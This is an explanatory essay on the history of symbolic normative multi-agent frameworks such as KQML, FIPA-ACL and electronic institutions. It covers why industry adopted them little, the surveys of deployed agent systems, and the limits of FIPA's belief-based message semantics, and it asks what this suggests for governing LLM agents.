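# Why symbolic normative multi-agent frameworks were little adopted, and what that predicts for the governance of LLM agents

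## What were these frameworks, and what problem were they built to solve?

Symbolic normative multi-agent frameworks are formal languages and software platforms that let separately written programs exchange messages with defined meanings and obey explicit rules. Researchers built most of them between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. "Symbolic" means that the meanings and rules are written in logic or code that a person can read, rather than stored as numbers inside a trained model. "Normative" means that the rules say what a program ought to do, and often what follows if it doesn't. The best-known examples are two message languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, and a family of rule-bound environments called electronic institutions. Industry adopted little of this work. It is being discussed again because companies now run agents built on large language models and need a way to govern them.

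In this literature, an agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf and decides for itself how to respond to messages and events. In ordinary software, one part of a program can call a function in another part, and the function runs. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fetch.ai* that early designers assumed one agent could not do this to another. It could only send a message, informing the other agent of something or requesting an action, and the receiver would decide what to do. A multi-agent system is made up of several agents that interact, whether they have one owner or many.

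### A fish auction among strangers

Some of this research grew out of a real fish auction that illustrates the problem well. In Blanes, a port in Catalonia, boats unload into a hall where an auction house, the *lonja*, sells the catch box by box. Noriega describes the procedure in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*. Staff label each box with its weight, variety and quality. The auctioneer starts at a high price and lowers it until a buyer says "mine", which commits the buyer to take the box and pay for it. The auction house can count on the money because it checked the buyer's credit before letting the buyer bid. Researchers turned the procedure into software called Fishmarket. MASFIT, a production system that grew out of it, let remote buyers send agents to bid in the real auctions of several ports at once.

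In an auction among strangers, a restaurant chain might buy its bidding agent from one software firm, a wholesaler might write its own, and the fishermen's cooperative might sell through an agent from a third supplier. No owner will let the others read the code, because it contains the bidding strategy. Such an auction is an open system, meaning that agents written and owned by outsiders can join it. If the auction house had written every agent, the system would be closed and much less difficult to build, since a single team can easily agree on formats, meanings and rules. Most systems were closed. Poslad (2007) reported in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* that the majority of agent models since the mid-1980s had led to homogeneous systems with a single developer. Public standards were meant to make open systems more common.

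The strangers first need a common message format. The wholesaler's agent has to tell whether an incoming message is a price, a request for one or an offer to buy. Agent languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL mark the type of each message with a performative, such as *inform*, *request* or *propose*. The idea comes from speech-act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats talking as a way of doing things, as when a buyer in Blanes buys fish by saying "mine". Poslad gives an example of a FIPA message in which a customer's agent asks a hotelier's agent for a suite. It starts with the performative *request* and names the sender and receiver. Other fields give the conversation pattern, the logical language of the content, the vocabulary (here "Hotel") and the booking itself. A bid for a box of hake could have the same structure, with *propose* as the performative and a fish-auction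 vocabulary.

The vocabulary field is needed because two agents can parse each other's messages correctly and still disagree about whether "20" means kilos or pounds, or whether a price is per kilo or per box. An ontology is a formal shared vocabulary that fixes what the terms in messages refer to. For the auction, it would define box, weight, variety and price, and how they relate. FIPA messages could name an ontology but, as Poslad notes, FIPA prescribed no particular way of representing one. An electronic institution is stricter, because the ontology is part of the institution and every agent that joins has to adopt it.

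The auction also needs norms, because a shared language doesn't settle who may speak when or what a bid commits the bidder to. A norm is an explicit rule stating what an agent in a given role must, may or must not do, often with a sanction for breaking it. Because norms apply to roles, the auction house can write rules for "buyers" before it knows who will turn up. Some norms carry over from the hall in Blanes, such as the rule that buyers settle their dues before they leave. Others become more pressing when the bidders are software. Noriega points out that two agents with the same buying strategy may bid identically and deadlock the auction unless the designers add a tie-break.

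FIPA standardised several conversation patterns, including auctions. Electronic institutions went further and modelled the whole environment in which agents interact. An electronic institution is software that admits agents in defined roles and allows only the interactions in its specification. Its designers assume that participants, who may be human, can communicate, but assume nothing else about their abilities, rationality or intentions. This is a sensible starting point when participants cannot read one another's code.

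Then there is cheating. The auction house can make a violation impossible, which researchers call regimentation. In Noriega's institutions every agent has a "governor" attached to it, a piece of software that the institution controls and that lets out only legitimate messages. A bid from a buyer without credit would simply never arrive. Or the auction house can let the act happen, detect it and impose a sanction afterwards, for example by barring a buyer who won a box and then failed to pay. That is enforcement. (Noriega uses the word for both.)

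Regimentation is often the better choice for payments, but it controls only what passes through the governor. No governor can stop a fisherman from selling his catch privately on the quay. Regimentation also removes discretion. Noriega's example is the medical protocol, which has to leave physicians room for atypical cases and unforeseen developments. Much of the work on normative multi-agent systems therefore concerns norms that agents can break, and what the system should do when they break them. De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, defines an institution along these lines, as a set of rules that can distinguish correct from incorrect actions, specify the obligations that correct actions create and the sanctions that incorrect ones incur, and keep a record of all this.

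### Where the frameworks came from

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came first. It grew out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, an early 1990s programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to make large knowledge bases shareable and reusable. Researchers designed KQML as an interface to these knowledge bases but soon used it for communication between agents. Its performatives, such as *ask*, *tell* and *achieve*, did not depend on any particular ontology or means of transport (Georgio, Forder and colleagues, 2025, *Coral Protocol*).

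FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, had corporate backing from the start. Chiariglione (1997), in *A guided tour to FIPA*, dates the idea to the second half of December 1995 and cites MPEG, the video-standards group, as evidence that standardising a generic technology could work. Representatives of five companies signed the founding papers in Geneva on 5 September 1996. The first directors came from BT, IBM and the Italian telecoms laboratory CSELT, and full membership cost 3,500 Swiss francs a year. The members chose four of twelve possible applications: a personal assistant, personal travel assistance, audio-visual entertainment, and the management of telecoms networks. They planned the first specification, FIPA 97, in seven parts. Three specified the technology (how to manage agents, how agents communicate, and how they deal with other software), and four explained how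 to build the chosen applications with it. Revised sets of specifications followed in 1998 and 2000. Poslad counts more than 60 members from over 20 countries that took part at some point. Developers mostly encountered the standard through an agent platform, the software that runs agents and lets them find and message one another. JADE, which began at CSELT, became the most widely deployed platform.

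FIPA's Swiss association came to an end in 2005, but its work continued under the IEEE, the engineers' association behind many computing standards. Georgio and colleagues, who are promoting a protocol of their own, are therefore wrong to write that FIPA "was dissolved" by the mid-2000s, and they cite nothing for the claim. According to FIPA's home page, its members voted unanimously in March 2005 to join the IEEE's Computer Society, and the IEEE accepted FIPA as its eleventh standards committee on 8 June. Poslad describes four working groups under way in 2007. A later group's template for documenting design methods became a full FIPA standard in January 2012. That July, in *FIPA wants you!*, the chair, Huget (2012), asked on an agents mailing list for volunteers to help turn the specifications into IEEE standards and offered that year's membership free.

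The home page, which carries a copyright date of 2022, describes FIPA as "currently not active". The organisation therefore changed its legal form in 2005 and became inactive some time after mid-2012. A working standards body supported the specifications for nearly sixteen years, so its supposed collapse in the mid-2000s can't explain why industry made little use of them.

Electronic institutions have a separate and more academic origin. De Vos traces the fish-market approach to Noriega's 1997 thesis and to work by Rodríguez-Aguilar in 2001. Over about a decade, the Barcelona group added a formal model and tools, including ISLANDER for writing an institution's rules and AMELI for running it. Designers using this approach work from the bottom up, writing individual conversations and then linking them. De Vos contrasts this with a top-down approach that begins with the norms. Normative programming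 languages support the top-down approach by letting a designer write obligations, prohibitions and sanctions directly, in a form a machine can execute.

"Normative multi-agent systems" is newer still as the name of a field. Its first international symposium was in 2005, with an introduction by Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen that Poslad cites. By then KQML was more than ten years old, and FIPA was already joining the IEEE.

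### Why the question has come back

An LLM agent uses a large language model to make its decisions. Surrounding software gives the model a goal and the latest events, the model writes what to do next, and the software carries it out, usually in a loop. A governance layer for such agents is software or a standard, separate from the model, that identifies agents, limits or records their actions, or sanctions them. In the auction, it might be a gateway that checks who owns each bidding agent and blocks any bid above that owner's limit.

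Newer protocols already do some of what these frameworks did. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP, November 2024) connects LLM agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A, April 2025) lets agents describe themselves and pass tasks to one another. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) reports that prompts now imply what explicit performatives used to state, and that the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different occasions. An LLM bidding agent could probably cope with a loosely worded offer for hake, but it is also harder to predict, which strengthens the case for keeping some rules outside the agent.

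Whether governance layers will end up little used, like FIPA, depends on why the older frameworks found so few users. People who have written about this give different reasons.

One complaint is the work of writing, checking and updating the formal rules or vocabularies that a framework needs. For example, somebody has to define "hake" and revise the definition of a box when the port changes its crates. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) blames complexity and the upkeep of ontologies, along with a poor fit with modern programming interfaces. A related complaint is brittleness. A brittle specification fails, or blocks useful behaviour, in cases its writers did not foresee, such as a box of mixed catch that fits no category. Even a specification that takes little work to write and maintain can be brittle. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues,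 2025) lists brittle ontologies among the problems of the earlier generations, along with the complexity of FIPA and its mismatch with the simple, stateless design of the web.

Other explanations concern incentives. Unilateral benefit is what an adopter gains from a standard or rule system even if nobody else adopts it. For a message language between strangers, it may be close to nothing, because a buying agent that can send FIPA messages is of little use until some auction house accepts them. Wooldridge and colleagues suggest that developers ignored agent platforms because too many were academic tools that did not fit the way software developers worked.

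The agents may also have been too limited to need governing. Petrova and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck was the agents' lack of general reasoning, which kept them from producing applications valuable enough to justify complex standards. Wooldridge and colleagues, three of whom work for the company whose agent platform their paper presents, make a similar case. They cite weak hardware, poor language processing and, above all, the difficulty of telling an agent what its owner wants. A human assistant booking a trip from London to Delhi knows without asking that nobody wants a nine-hour stopover in Moscow to save £10. Early agents lacked this kind of knowledge, and no owner could have listed every such preference in advance.

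These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the obstacle was that agents were too weak, it is largely gone. If it was cost or brittleness, much depends on whether language models can write and apply rules better than people with logic editors could. If nobody had a reason to adopt first, more capable agents may change little, and the main question about each proposed layer is whether it helps a single adopter, as a log or a spending limit might, or helps only once many others have adopted it. Any such forecast is inferred from one period of history, and it could be wrong even if its explanation of the 1990s is right, because the companies, the agents and the risks have changed.

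## Did they really fail?

People who say that multi-agent systems failed may mean that companies did not run systems of agents, that they ran them without the platforms and standards researchers had built, or that they made no use of explicit norms and electronic institutions. One of these can be true without the others. A steelworks can schedule production with agents its own programmers wrote from scratch, and a telecoms company can run a FIPA platform without writing any norms. *Application Domains*, by Padget, Aldewereld and colleagues, discusses applications of social coordination separately because they have characteristics that conventional multi-agent systems lack. The number of agent systems in use is therefore weak evidence of how widely norms were adopted.

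### How many agent systems were in use

The best count of working applications comes from two agent researchers, Jörg Müller and Klaus Fischer. Their *Please participate* (2012) asked readers of an agents mailing list to nominate up to three applications each, or more if they filled in the form again. Readers could nominate their own work, including unpublished work. To qualify, an application had to have gone into use in 2000 or later and to have agent research at its core, whether or not its owner used the word "agent".

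The online survey produced 103 nominations. Müller and Fischer also went through eight years of industry and applications papers from AAMAS, the field's main conference, and found 99 applications. They wrote directly to companies and academics who seemed unlikely to answer a public call. After merging the lists and removing duplicates and irrelevant entries, they had 152 applications. They sent a fact sheet to a contact person for each one and got 89 back.

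Müller and Fischer (2014), in *Application Impact of Multi-agent Systems and Technologies*, sorted the 152 applications by maturity. Forty-six were, or had once been, in everyday operation at a company or public body. Another 55 had been trialled on live data in such organisations, and 46 were research prototypes that had got no further than offline tests. The remaining five, which included technology challenges and standards work, were not applications in the strict sense. Developers or owners confirmed the status of 76% of the operational group. For the rest, Müller and Fischer relied on publications, websites and personal contacts.

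Industry did use agents. Companies and government bodies built 26 of the 46 by themselves and 16 more with academics; the other four were purely academic. One of the 46 matched live kidney donors with patients across the United States, another scheduled a fleet of oil tankers, and flight controllers in NASA's Mission Control relied on another around the clock.

It is still a short list for a worldwide search covering twelve years, by people who hoped to find a lot. It is also concentrated, with four firms accounting for 14 of the 46 entries: Telefónica has five, all versions of one system called KOWLAN; Telecom Italia has four; the Swiss firm Whitestein has three; and Agent-Oriented Software (AOS), which sells tools for building agents, has two. By sector, telecoms has nine entries, as does logistics and manufacturing. Müller and Fischer themselves wrote of "niche markets", and noted that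 Siemens and Motorola seemed to have left the field.

Nobody knows how many scheduling or network-management systems companies built without agents in the same years. The survey therefore shows that agent systems existed and roughly where, but not their market share.

Müller and Fischer also checked whether such systems lasted. AgentLink, a European network that promoted agent technology from 1998 to 2006, had published eight case studies of prominent applications. The case studies were written in 2004 and 2005, and about eight years later half of the applications were still running.

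| Application | Who was involved | Status at the time of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive transport networks | Whitestein | In use |
| Human variability in simulated military forces | AOS, UK Ministry of Defence | In use |
| Scheduling of cargo fleets | Magenta, Tankers International | In use |
| Self-organising communications | Almende, ASK CS | In use |
| Factory modelling | EuroBios, SCA Packaging | Once in use, since dropped |
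| Chilled-water automation | Rockwell, Czech Technical University | Prototype, never sold |
| Combined Systems | D-CIS, Thales | Research project with no successor |
| International vehicle insurance | Acklin | Unknown |

They considered four out of eight a good result, since three or four of every ten venture-backed start-ups fail completely and only two produce substantial returns. The comparison is slightly generous to the agents, because AgentLink had picked these applications for looking promising, and a system can stay in use without earning anyone a substantial return. But it is hard to call it a failure when half of a group of bespoke industrial systems survive for eight years. Some of the others were useful too. The Czech team, for example, used results from the chilled-water project in later applications.

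### Whether they used the platforms and standards

Seventy-five of the fact sheets recorded which agent platform the developers had used, if any, and in 24 of these they had used none. JADE, the FIPA platform described earlier, was used in 13 applications, its extension WADE in 11, and a family of products from AOS in 12. The rest of the field was fragmented, with 20 platforms and tools appearing in one application each.

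The operational systems were more likely to use a platform. Of the 30 that reported whether they used one, six (20%) did not, compared with 18 (40%) of the other 45 applications. Only five of the 30 ran on a platform that no other application used. Müller and Fischer thought this might mean that dedicated platforms help a business succeed.

That may be so, but they also pointed to a simpler explanation. Telecom Italia was behind JADE and WADE, Telefónica behind KOWLAN, AOS behind Jack, and Whitestein behind the Living Systems tools, and these four firms built many of the successful applications. A company that has paid for a platform is likely to build on it, so its use of the platform is weak evidence that outsiders would have found it worth adopting.

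Developers can also use a platform without needing the standard it implements. JADE lets agents exchange FIPA messages, so every JADE application is in some sense a FIPA application. But if Telecom Italia writes all the agents in its own network-management system, it gains little from using messages that an outsider's agent could parse. The survey has no figures on which message standards the applications used, or on how many let outsiders connect their own agents, so we can't tell from it how often FIPA served its founders' purpose.

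Other reviews by people close to industry reached similar conclusions. In *Agents in Industry*, an introduction to the best industrial papers from AAMAS 2005, Pechoucek and Thompson (2006) credited ontologies and FIPA standards with settling many questions of syntax, but wrote that integrating meanings was still a problem and that web technologies seemed to have taken the lead in that area. Thompson worked for British Telecom, which had helped to run FIPA from the start. In *Industrial deployment of multi-agent technologies*, Pěchouček and Mařík (2008) looked at several application domains and four cases in depth. They found strong industrial involvement, but also agent concepts and techniques that industry had not fully exploited.

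### Whether anyone used norms

The list of 46 operational applications gives the name, sector and owner of each, but not the techniques it uses, so finding norms in the list takes some investigation. Number 116, INNSIST, stands out. It is a hotel information system from Grupo TCA, a software company in Monterrey, Mexico.

TCA had sold hotel software since 1986. *A Hotel Information System implementation using MAS technology* (Robles, Noriega and colleagues, 2006) describes a version of that software rebuilt with agents, which was running in ten Mexican hotels with 2,040 rooms. Noriega also helped to invent electronic institutions at the Blanes fish market. In the hotel system, a workflow engine read a script for a task, then called one agent to fetch the relevant business rules and another to query the database. A third agent displayed the results in a form on the user's screen.

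The hotel system was not yet an electronic institution. Robles and his co-authors say its one major limitation was that the engine had no control over what the agents said to each other, which is what an electronic institution is meant to control. They had to hardwire the code for alternative procedures instead. An institution engine was under construction, and they presented the hotel system as a first step towards it.

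Two years later, one of TCA's founders made a larger claim in his doctoral thesis, *Enabling Intelligent Organizations* (Robles Pompa, 2008). He based the whole framework on electronic institutions and reported that he had built it, deployed it and shown that it worked in a hotel management system. The abstract repeats a passage from the 2006 paper almost word for word, with two changes. The 2006 passage says the team had deployed "the part of the framework" that consisted of middleware and agents, while the thesis says Robles Pompa had deployed the framework. The "workflow scripts" that the middleware read in 2006 also became "performative scripts", a name that echoes the "performative structure" of an electronic institution, its map of linked conversations. An appendix sets out how his version differs from the standard model.

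INNSIST therefore probably ran on a modified electronic institution by 2008, though it is less clear how much of the hotels' daily work went through it. None of the other 45 systems has a name or owner that suggests an electronic institution or a normative programming language, but some may have had explicit norms inside them anyway. MASFIT, the fish-auction system that Noriega described as in production, is not among the 46, so the survey may have missed other cases too.

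Normative frameworks thus have one probable case of adoption and an unknown number of hidden ones. Even the probable case was far from the original idea. The fish auction needed an institution because the bidders' agents came from strangers, whereas TCA used its agents to organise its own product, where they mediated between hotel staff and the company's databases.

### What the survey got wrong in each direction

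Academics proposed 61% of the applications. They would have known about their own and their colleagues' projects, but could easily have missed a system that a company built and never published. Müller and Fischer suspected that secrecy was hiding some successes in the defence sector. They also reported that owners were often reluctant to share data about systems that resembled agent systems but were not called that.

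The best example is the software that bids for advertisers in AdWords, Google's system for selling advertising. Several researchers nominated it. An advertiser states a goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible for under $1,000 a day, and an agent bids on the advertiser's behalf. David Parkes, one of the nominators, called it a "truly agent-based market system". Müller and Fischer included the software in the list of 46 even though they tried many times to get an answer from the responsible engineers at Google and never got one.

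If AdWords counts as an agent system, it is a large success for agents, but not for the standards. It is as if the *lonja* in the Blanes auction had written a bidding agent for every buyer. Advertisers have competing interests, but one company designed all the agents, so the system is closed and does not need FIPA, a public ontology or a governor to enforce rules on agents built by outsiders.

Siri's origins are a similar case. Apple acquired some of the results of CALO, a DARPA-funded assistant project, and they became the technical basis for Siri. CALO had included PTIME, an agent that negotiated meeting times with other people's agents. A senior scientist at SRI, which had developed PTIME, told Müller and Fischer that parts of CALO had gone into government systems and start-ups, but that he or she did not consider any of the deployed components a multi-agent system.

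Michael Luck of AgentLink predicted that agent systems would no longer be called agent systems as larger infrastructures absorbed them, according to *Where now for agent-based computing*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service. His point is reasonable but risky to rely on, because enthusiasts could use it to claim almost any successful software as an agent system after the fact.

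The figure of 46 could be too low, because companies kept quiet, or too high, because researchers used the word "agent" loosely. This possible error matters much less for public standards and shared institutions. Although a company can keep an internal agent system secret for years, outsiders have to know about a standard before they can connect their agents through it. If open marketplaces full of FIPA agents had been common in 2012, agent researchers would have been among the first to hear of them.

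### Other ways of counting

A survey that Frank and Virginia Dignum ran in 2008 and published in 2010 had given a gloomier picture. According to Müller and Fischer, the Dignums got few responses, mostly from academics. They thought this might be partly because the mailing lists they used were read mainly by academics, but they also suspected that there were few real applications to report.

The later survey found many more systems by adding conference papers and personal letters to its search, which suggests that relying on mailing lists was part of the reason the earlier survey found so few. It doesn't entirely refute the suspicion, though, because 46 is still "not many" compared with what people expected in the late 1990s, when Disney, Siemens and Daimler were taking part in agent conferences. Like the later survey, the Dignums found that platforms were highly fragmented.

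One could count publications instead. In the 2026 version of their history, Petrova and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for three sets of terms and divided each year's results by that year's total number of computer-science works. "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" peaked in 2003 at 43.6 works per 100,000. "Semantic web service", a term from the later effort to make web data readable by machines, peaked in 2008 at 142.5. "Agentic AI" reached 272.7 in 2025 and 806.6 in the first five months of 2026.

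OpenAlex covers computer-science conferences poorly before 2002, and the number of works it holds nearly doubles from 154,000 in 2001 to 294,000 in 2002. Shares from before 2002 therefore come out too high, so Petrova and colleagues start their comparison in that year. This leaves the 1990s, when researchers created KQML and FIPA, largely outside the measurement. Agent communication languages were a small subject even at their peak in 2003, with roughly 130 publications if OpenAlex held about as many works that year as in 2002.

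The search terms are not equivalent either, because "agent communication language" is a technical term for one component, while "agentic AI" is a fashionable label for a whole field. Petrova and colleagues note that interest in "multi-agent system" and "intelligent agent" lasted for more than two decades, so researchers can hardly have given up on agents when they stopped writing about message languages.

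None of this measures use. Many of the prototypes Müller and Fischer found came from conference papers and were never deployed, and they noted in their mailing-list appeal that journals and conferences do not usually select work for its practical impact. A technology can also disappear from the journals because it works and nobody has anything new to say about it. Few researchers now publish on the basic email protocols, for example. The fall in papers about FIPA's language after 2003 would look much the same whether industry had adopted the language or ignored it. Only counts of deployed systems can show which happened, and they suggest that all but a few firms ignored it.

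### What survived into the 2020s

By the time of the survey, agents were best established in telecoms, where Telecom Italia and Telefónica used them to help run their networks. German steelmaker Saarstahl had two agent systems in operation, both developed with the research centre DFKI, and a Swedish company controlled district heating with agents. Some of these systems may still be running, but the published evidence for them is more than a decade old, and it is unclear whether Telecom Italia still depends on JADE or WADE in 2026.

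Industrial control kept its own research community, partly under the IEEE. *A Survey on Factors that Impact*, which came out of this work in the mid-2010s, examined what was holding back "massive" industrial adoption, so its authors evidently did not think it had happened. The IEEE later approved a recommended practice, 2660.1-2020, for connecting software agents to low-level automation. It covers how an agent communicates with a machine, which is a more modest task than letting strangers' agents trade with each other.

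Researchers are now proposing agents built on language models for the same factories. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, screened 2,341 publications on industrial agents that use large pretrained models and kept 88. Three quarters of these described systems at the prototype and early validation stage, and only eight (9.1%) offered evidence close to deployment. This count of papers has the weaknesses just described, and it can't be compared directly with the 46 systems of 2012 because Müller and Fischer had asked specifically for deployed ones.

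The comparison with conventional industrial agents is more informative. Henkel and colleagues compared the newer agents with those in an earlier review of 145 publications on industrial agents and digital twins, which are software models of physical equipment. The newer agents were 37 percentage points more likely to interact with people, 35 points more likely to deal with uncertainty, and 39 points less likely to negotiate. The two reviews chose their papers differently, so the exact gaps mean little, but the direction makes sense because engineers mostly use the new agents to assist human staff. The older systems specialised in bargaining between agents, as when one announces a task and others bid for it. Henkel and colleagues suggest that the two kinds may complement each other, and on this evidence the new agents have not simply taken over the older ones' work.

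### What exactly failed

Enough time has now passed to judge the field. In 2012, its defenders could still say it was too early. Müller and Fischer cited a study of software engineering which found that a good idea typically takes at least 10 to 20 years to get from first research to widespread practice, and agent research was then only about 20 years old. FIPA planned its first specifications almost thirty years ago, and by its own account it is no longer active.

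The plan for open systems failed. Companies did not let outsiders' agents join their systems through FIPA or KQML on any scale the surveys could detect, and they did not use electronic institutions or normative languages to police those agents. Agents inside a single company did moderately well in a few sectors, some of them on FIPA-compliant platforms, and at least one company probably built a product on an electronic institution. Explanations for low adoption therefore have to account for why a firm such as Telecom Italia would run agents on its own platform for its own purposes, while agents from different owners rarely interacted under shared rules.

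## Why could agents that followed FIPA or KQML still not understand or check one another?

Two agents could follow FIPA's standards fully and still be unable to work together. FIPA standardised the form of a message but left most of its content to the two parties. It also defined each type of message partly by what the sender believes, which no one else can observe. These gaps matter little within one company, but they matter a lot between parties that don't know each other.

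### What a request takes for granted

Poslad's hotel-booking request has seven fields. Each works only if the two sides already have something in common.

| Field | Value in the hotel message | What both sides need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | request | The same idea of what a request is |
| Sender | customer@homenet.com | A naming scheme, and a way to find the network address behind a name |
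| Receiver | hotelier@foo.com | The same naming scheme |
| Protocol | FIPA-Request | The same script of possible replies, such as *agree* or *refuse* |
| Language | FIPA-SL0 | Software that can parse this logical language |
| Ontology | Hotel | The same vocabulary under that name |
| Content | Book a suite, with dates of arrival and departure | The same meaning for "suite" and for each date |

The ontology and the content cause the most trouble. "Hotel" only names a vocabulary, so both agents need the same version of the vocabulary itself. Suppose the customer's software treats the departure date as the morning the guest leaves, while the hotel's treats it as the last night of the stay. Both agents parse the message without an error, and the hotel bills the guest for one night too many. The printed example also has two hyphens in the arrival date but one in the departure date. A strict parser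 might reject the message over this difference, which a person would overlook.

FIPA's message standard left the receiver to interpret a message's content and noted that the two sides might interpret some expressions differently (FIPA, 2002). It also didn't require a single content language. A companion document defining 22 message types includes one example with content in Prolog, a logic programming language, and another with content in "vb", presumably Visual Basic (FIPA, 2002). An agent that reads only Prolog could therefore receive a valid message in Visual Basic and be unable to understand it.

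FIPA required little of a compliant agent. Of the thirteen message fields in the standard, only the performative, which names the message type, was compulsory. FIPA warned, however, that agents that left out other fields might not interoperate. An agent had to support only one of the 22 message types, *not-understood*, so a program that gave that reply to every message would have met this part of the standard. The agent was supposed to include a reason, but FIPA did not guarantee that the other agent would understand it.

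Poslad also found that no common model linked the layers of the FIPA standard. FIPA defined its message types in a modal logic, which has special operators for notions such as belief. It drew its conversation patterns as diagrams that machines could not interpret, and it specified the message structure as plain syntax. Software therefore had no easy way to check that a *request* contained an action to perform, or that a query contained a blank for the answer. For example, a message labelled *request* might only state that the hotel has a pool, and a parser that checked each layer separately could miss the mismatch. In 2005, Cranefield and colleagues proposed a single ontology to link the layers, but Poslad thought this would make messages harder to parse and slow down busy systems.

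### KQML and its dialects

KQML also separated the envelope from the content. In *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou and Finin describe an agent that asks a stock server for the price of IBM shares. The performative is *ask-one*, the ontology is NYSE-TICKS, and the content is a query in a language called LPROLOG. The server replies with *tell* and the price, 114. KQML software ignores the content, except to find where it ends.

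For its first few years, KQML had only an informal, partial account of what its performatives meant. Its designers also left the list of performatives open, so an agent could support just one or two of them, and a community of developers could add its own. As a result, many dialects developed.

Labrou and Finin later supplied formal definitions for KQML, which state what must hold before a message, after it, and at the end of the exchange. Under their definition of *tell*, the sender must know that the receiver wants the information. A KQML agent therefore can't use *tell* to volunteer a price, so they suggested adding *proactive-tell*. FIPA's nearest equivalent, *inform*, has no such condition. Labrou and Finin concluded that an exact translation between the two languages was impossible, even though messages in both look the same apart from the names of some performatives.

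Labrou and Finin largely blamed practical details, rather than logic, for the failure of systems to connect. Each system had its own home-made software for parsing and queuing messages and for naming and finding other agents. A sender field containing "labrou", for example, did not indicate a network address. There was also no public service where a new agent could register simply by sending a message.

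### Agentcities and the price of a shared vocabulary

FIPA did better with these basics. At FIPA meetings in 1999 and 2001, engineers tested whether three agent platforms, JADE, FIPA-OS and ZEUS, could work together. According to Poslad, the core functions needed only minor changes to interoperate.

Agentcities, a group of European projects, tried to create a global open network in which FIPA agents could find and use each other's services. The main project ran from 2001 to 2003, and nearly 150 separate multi-agent systems joined the testbed through a sister project.

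Poslad's list of results from the Agentcities project includes a test suite for platforms, a reference model for making services from different sources understand each other, a framework for combining services, and several services built on ontologies. The project would not have needed most of these if FIPA compliance had been enough for strangers' agents to trade. Agentcities did show that research teams that wanted the network to succeed could agree on such additions. Competing companies had less in common, and each would have preferred its own vocabulary to a rival's.

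Agreement also takes more work as the number of participants grows. If 150 hotel and travel systems each have their own vocabulary and all have to work with one another, they form 11,175 pairs, and each pair needs a translation. A common vocabulary cuts this to 150 translations, one for each system, but the 150 owners have to agree on what "suite" means, and agree again whenever the vocabulary changes.

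FIPA's competitors had not solved this problem either. In 2007 Poslad observed that most business standards still dealt mainly with syntax, and expected widespread agreement on the meaning of data and services to take at least another decade. Programmers at each end had to settle the meaning themselves by reading documentation or asking. This is tedious but manageable for a company with few trading partners.

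### What "inform" means in FIPA's logic

Even with a shared vocabulary that let agents understand each other's messages, no one could have checked whether an agent was using the message types correctly, because of how FIPA defined them.

FIPA's approach goes back to ARCOL, a language submitted for standardisation in *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*. ARCOL came from ARTIMIS, a system built around a "rational unit" and a theory of communication and cooperation. FIPA likewise defined messages in terms of the mental states of a rational agent. Its definition of *inform* has three lines:

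```
⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩
FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
RE: Bⱼφ
```

The first line reads "agent *i* informs agent *j* that φ", where φ is any proposition, such as "this box holds 20 kilos of hake".

FP stands for feasibility precondition, a condition that must be true of the sender before it may send the message. Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Bifⱼφ is short for Bⱼφ ∨ Bⱼ¬φ, which means that *j* firmly believes either φ or ¬φ. Uifⱼφ means that *j* is uncertain about φ but thinks one of φ and ¬φ is more likely than the other.

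RE stands for rational effect, the result that the sender hopes to achieve. Here it is Bⱼφ, meaning that *j* believes φ.

Under FIPA, an agent may inform another agent of a claim only if it believes the claim and does not think the other already has an opinion about it. The sender needn't investigate what the receiver believes, and it can't count on the message's "rational effect", which is that the receiver comes to believe the claim. FIPA left the receiver free to disbelieve a sender it didn't trust.

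The definition of *request* is similar. The customer's agent must believe that the hotelier's agent would be the one to make the booking, and must not believe that the hotelier's agent already intends to make it. The rational effect is a completed booking.

### Why an outsider cannot test compliance

Suppose two sellers' agents each inform a buyer that a box holds 20 kilos of hake. One agent's scales read 20 kilos, but the other's read 15, and that agent is lying. Only the liar has broken FIPA's rule, but the two messages are identical apart from the sender's name. If the buyer weighs the liar's box and finds 15 kilos, this proves that the statement was false, but not that the sender disbelieved it, because the seller's scales might have been wrong.

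Even an agent's source code might not show what the agent believes. FIPA avoided prescribing how to build an agent, and allowed the agent's goals and intentions to be implicit in the programming assumptions of a simple Java program, which may contain nothing labelled as a belief. If yesterday's weight is still in the program's database, one engineer could say that the agent believes the figure, and another that the agent merely hasn't deleted it.

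FIPA required agents that claimed to conform to behave in accordance with the formal definitions, but conceded that it had not solved the problem of testing whether they did. Both statements appear in an annex that FIPA headed "Informative" but declared to be normative. Pitt and Mamdani had already complained in 1999 that they couldn't tell whether the definitions were guidance for developers or conditions that agents had to satisfy. Poslad reports that they had used FIPA's specifications in MARINER, a project on controlling the load in telecoms networks.

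*Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages* (Wooldridge, 2000) defines a language's semantics as verifiable if an independent observer can determine whether an agent conforms to it. Poslad cites Wooldridge as arguing that FIPA's semantics fails this test. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) had offered an alternative language that made checking realistic, using techniques from the theory of reactive systems, which are programs that run continuously and respond to their surroundings. However, the check requires access to the agent's program, which bidders in an auction keep secret.

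Another option is for everybody to use the same programming language. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gave messages a formal meaning within one agent programming language. This helps a team that writes all its agents in that language, but unrelated teams would first have to agree to adopt it.

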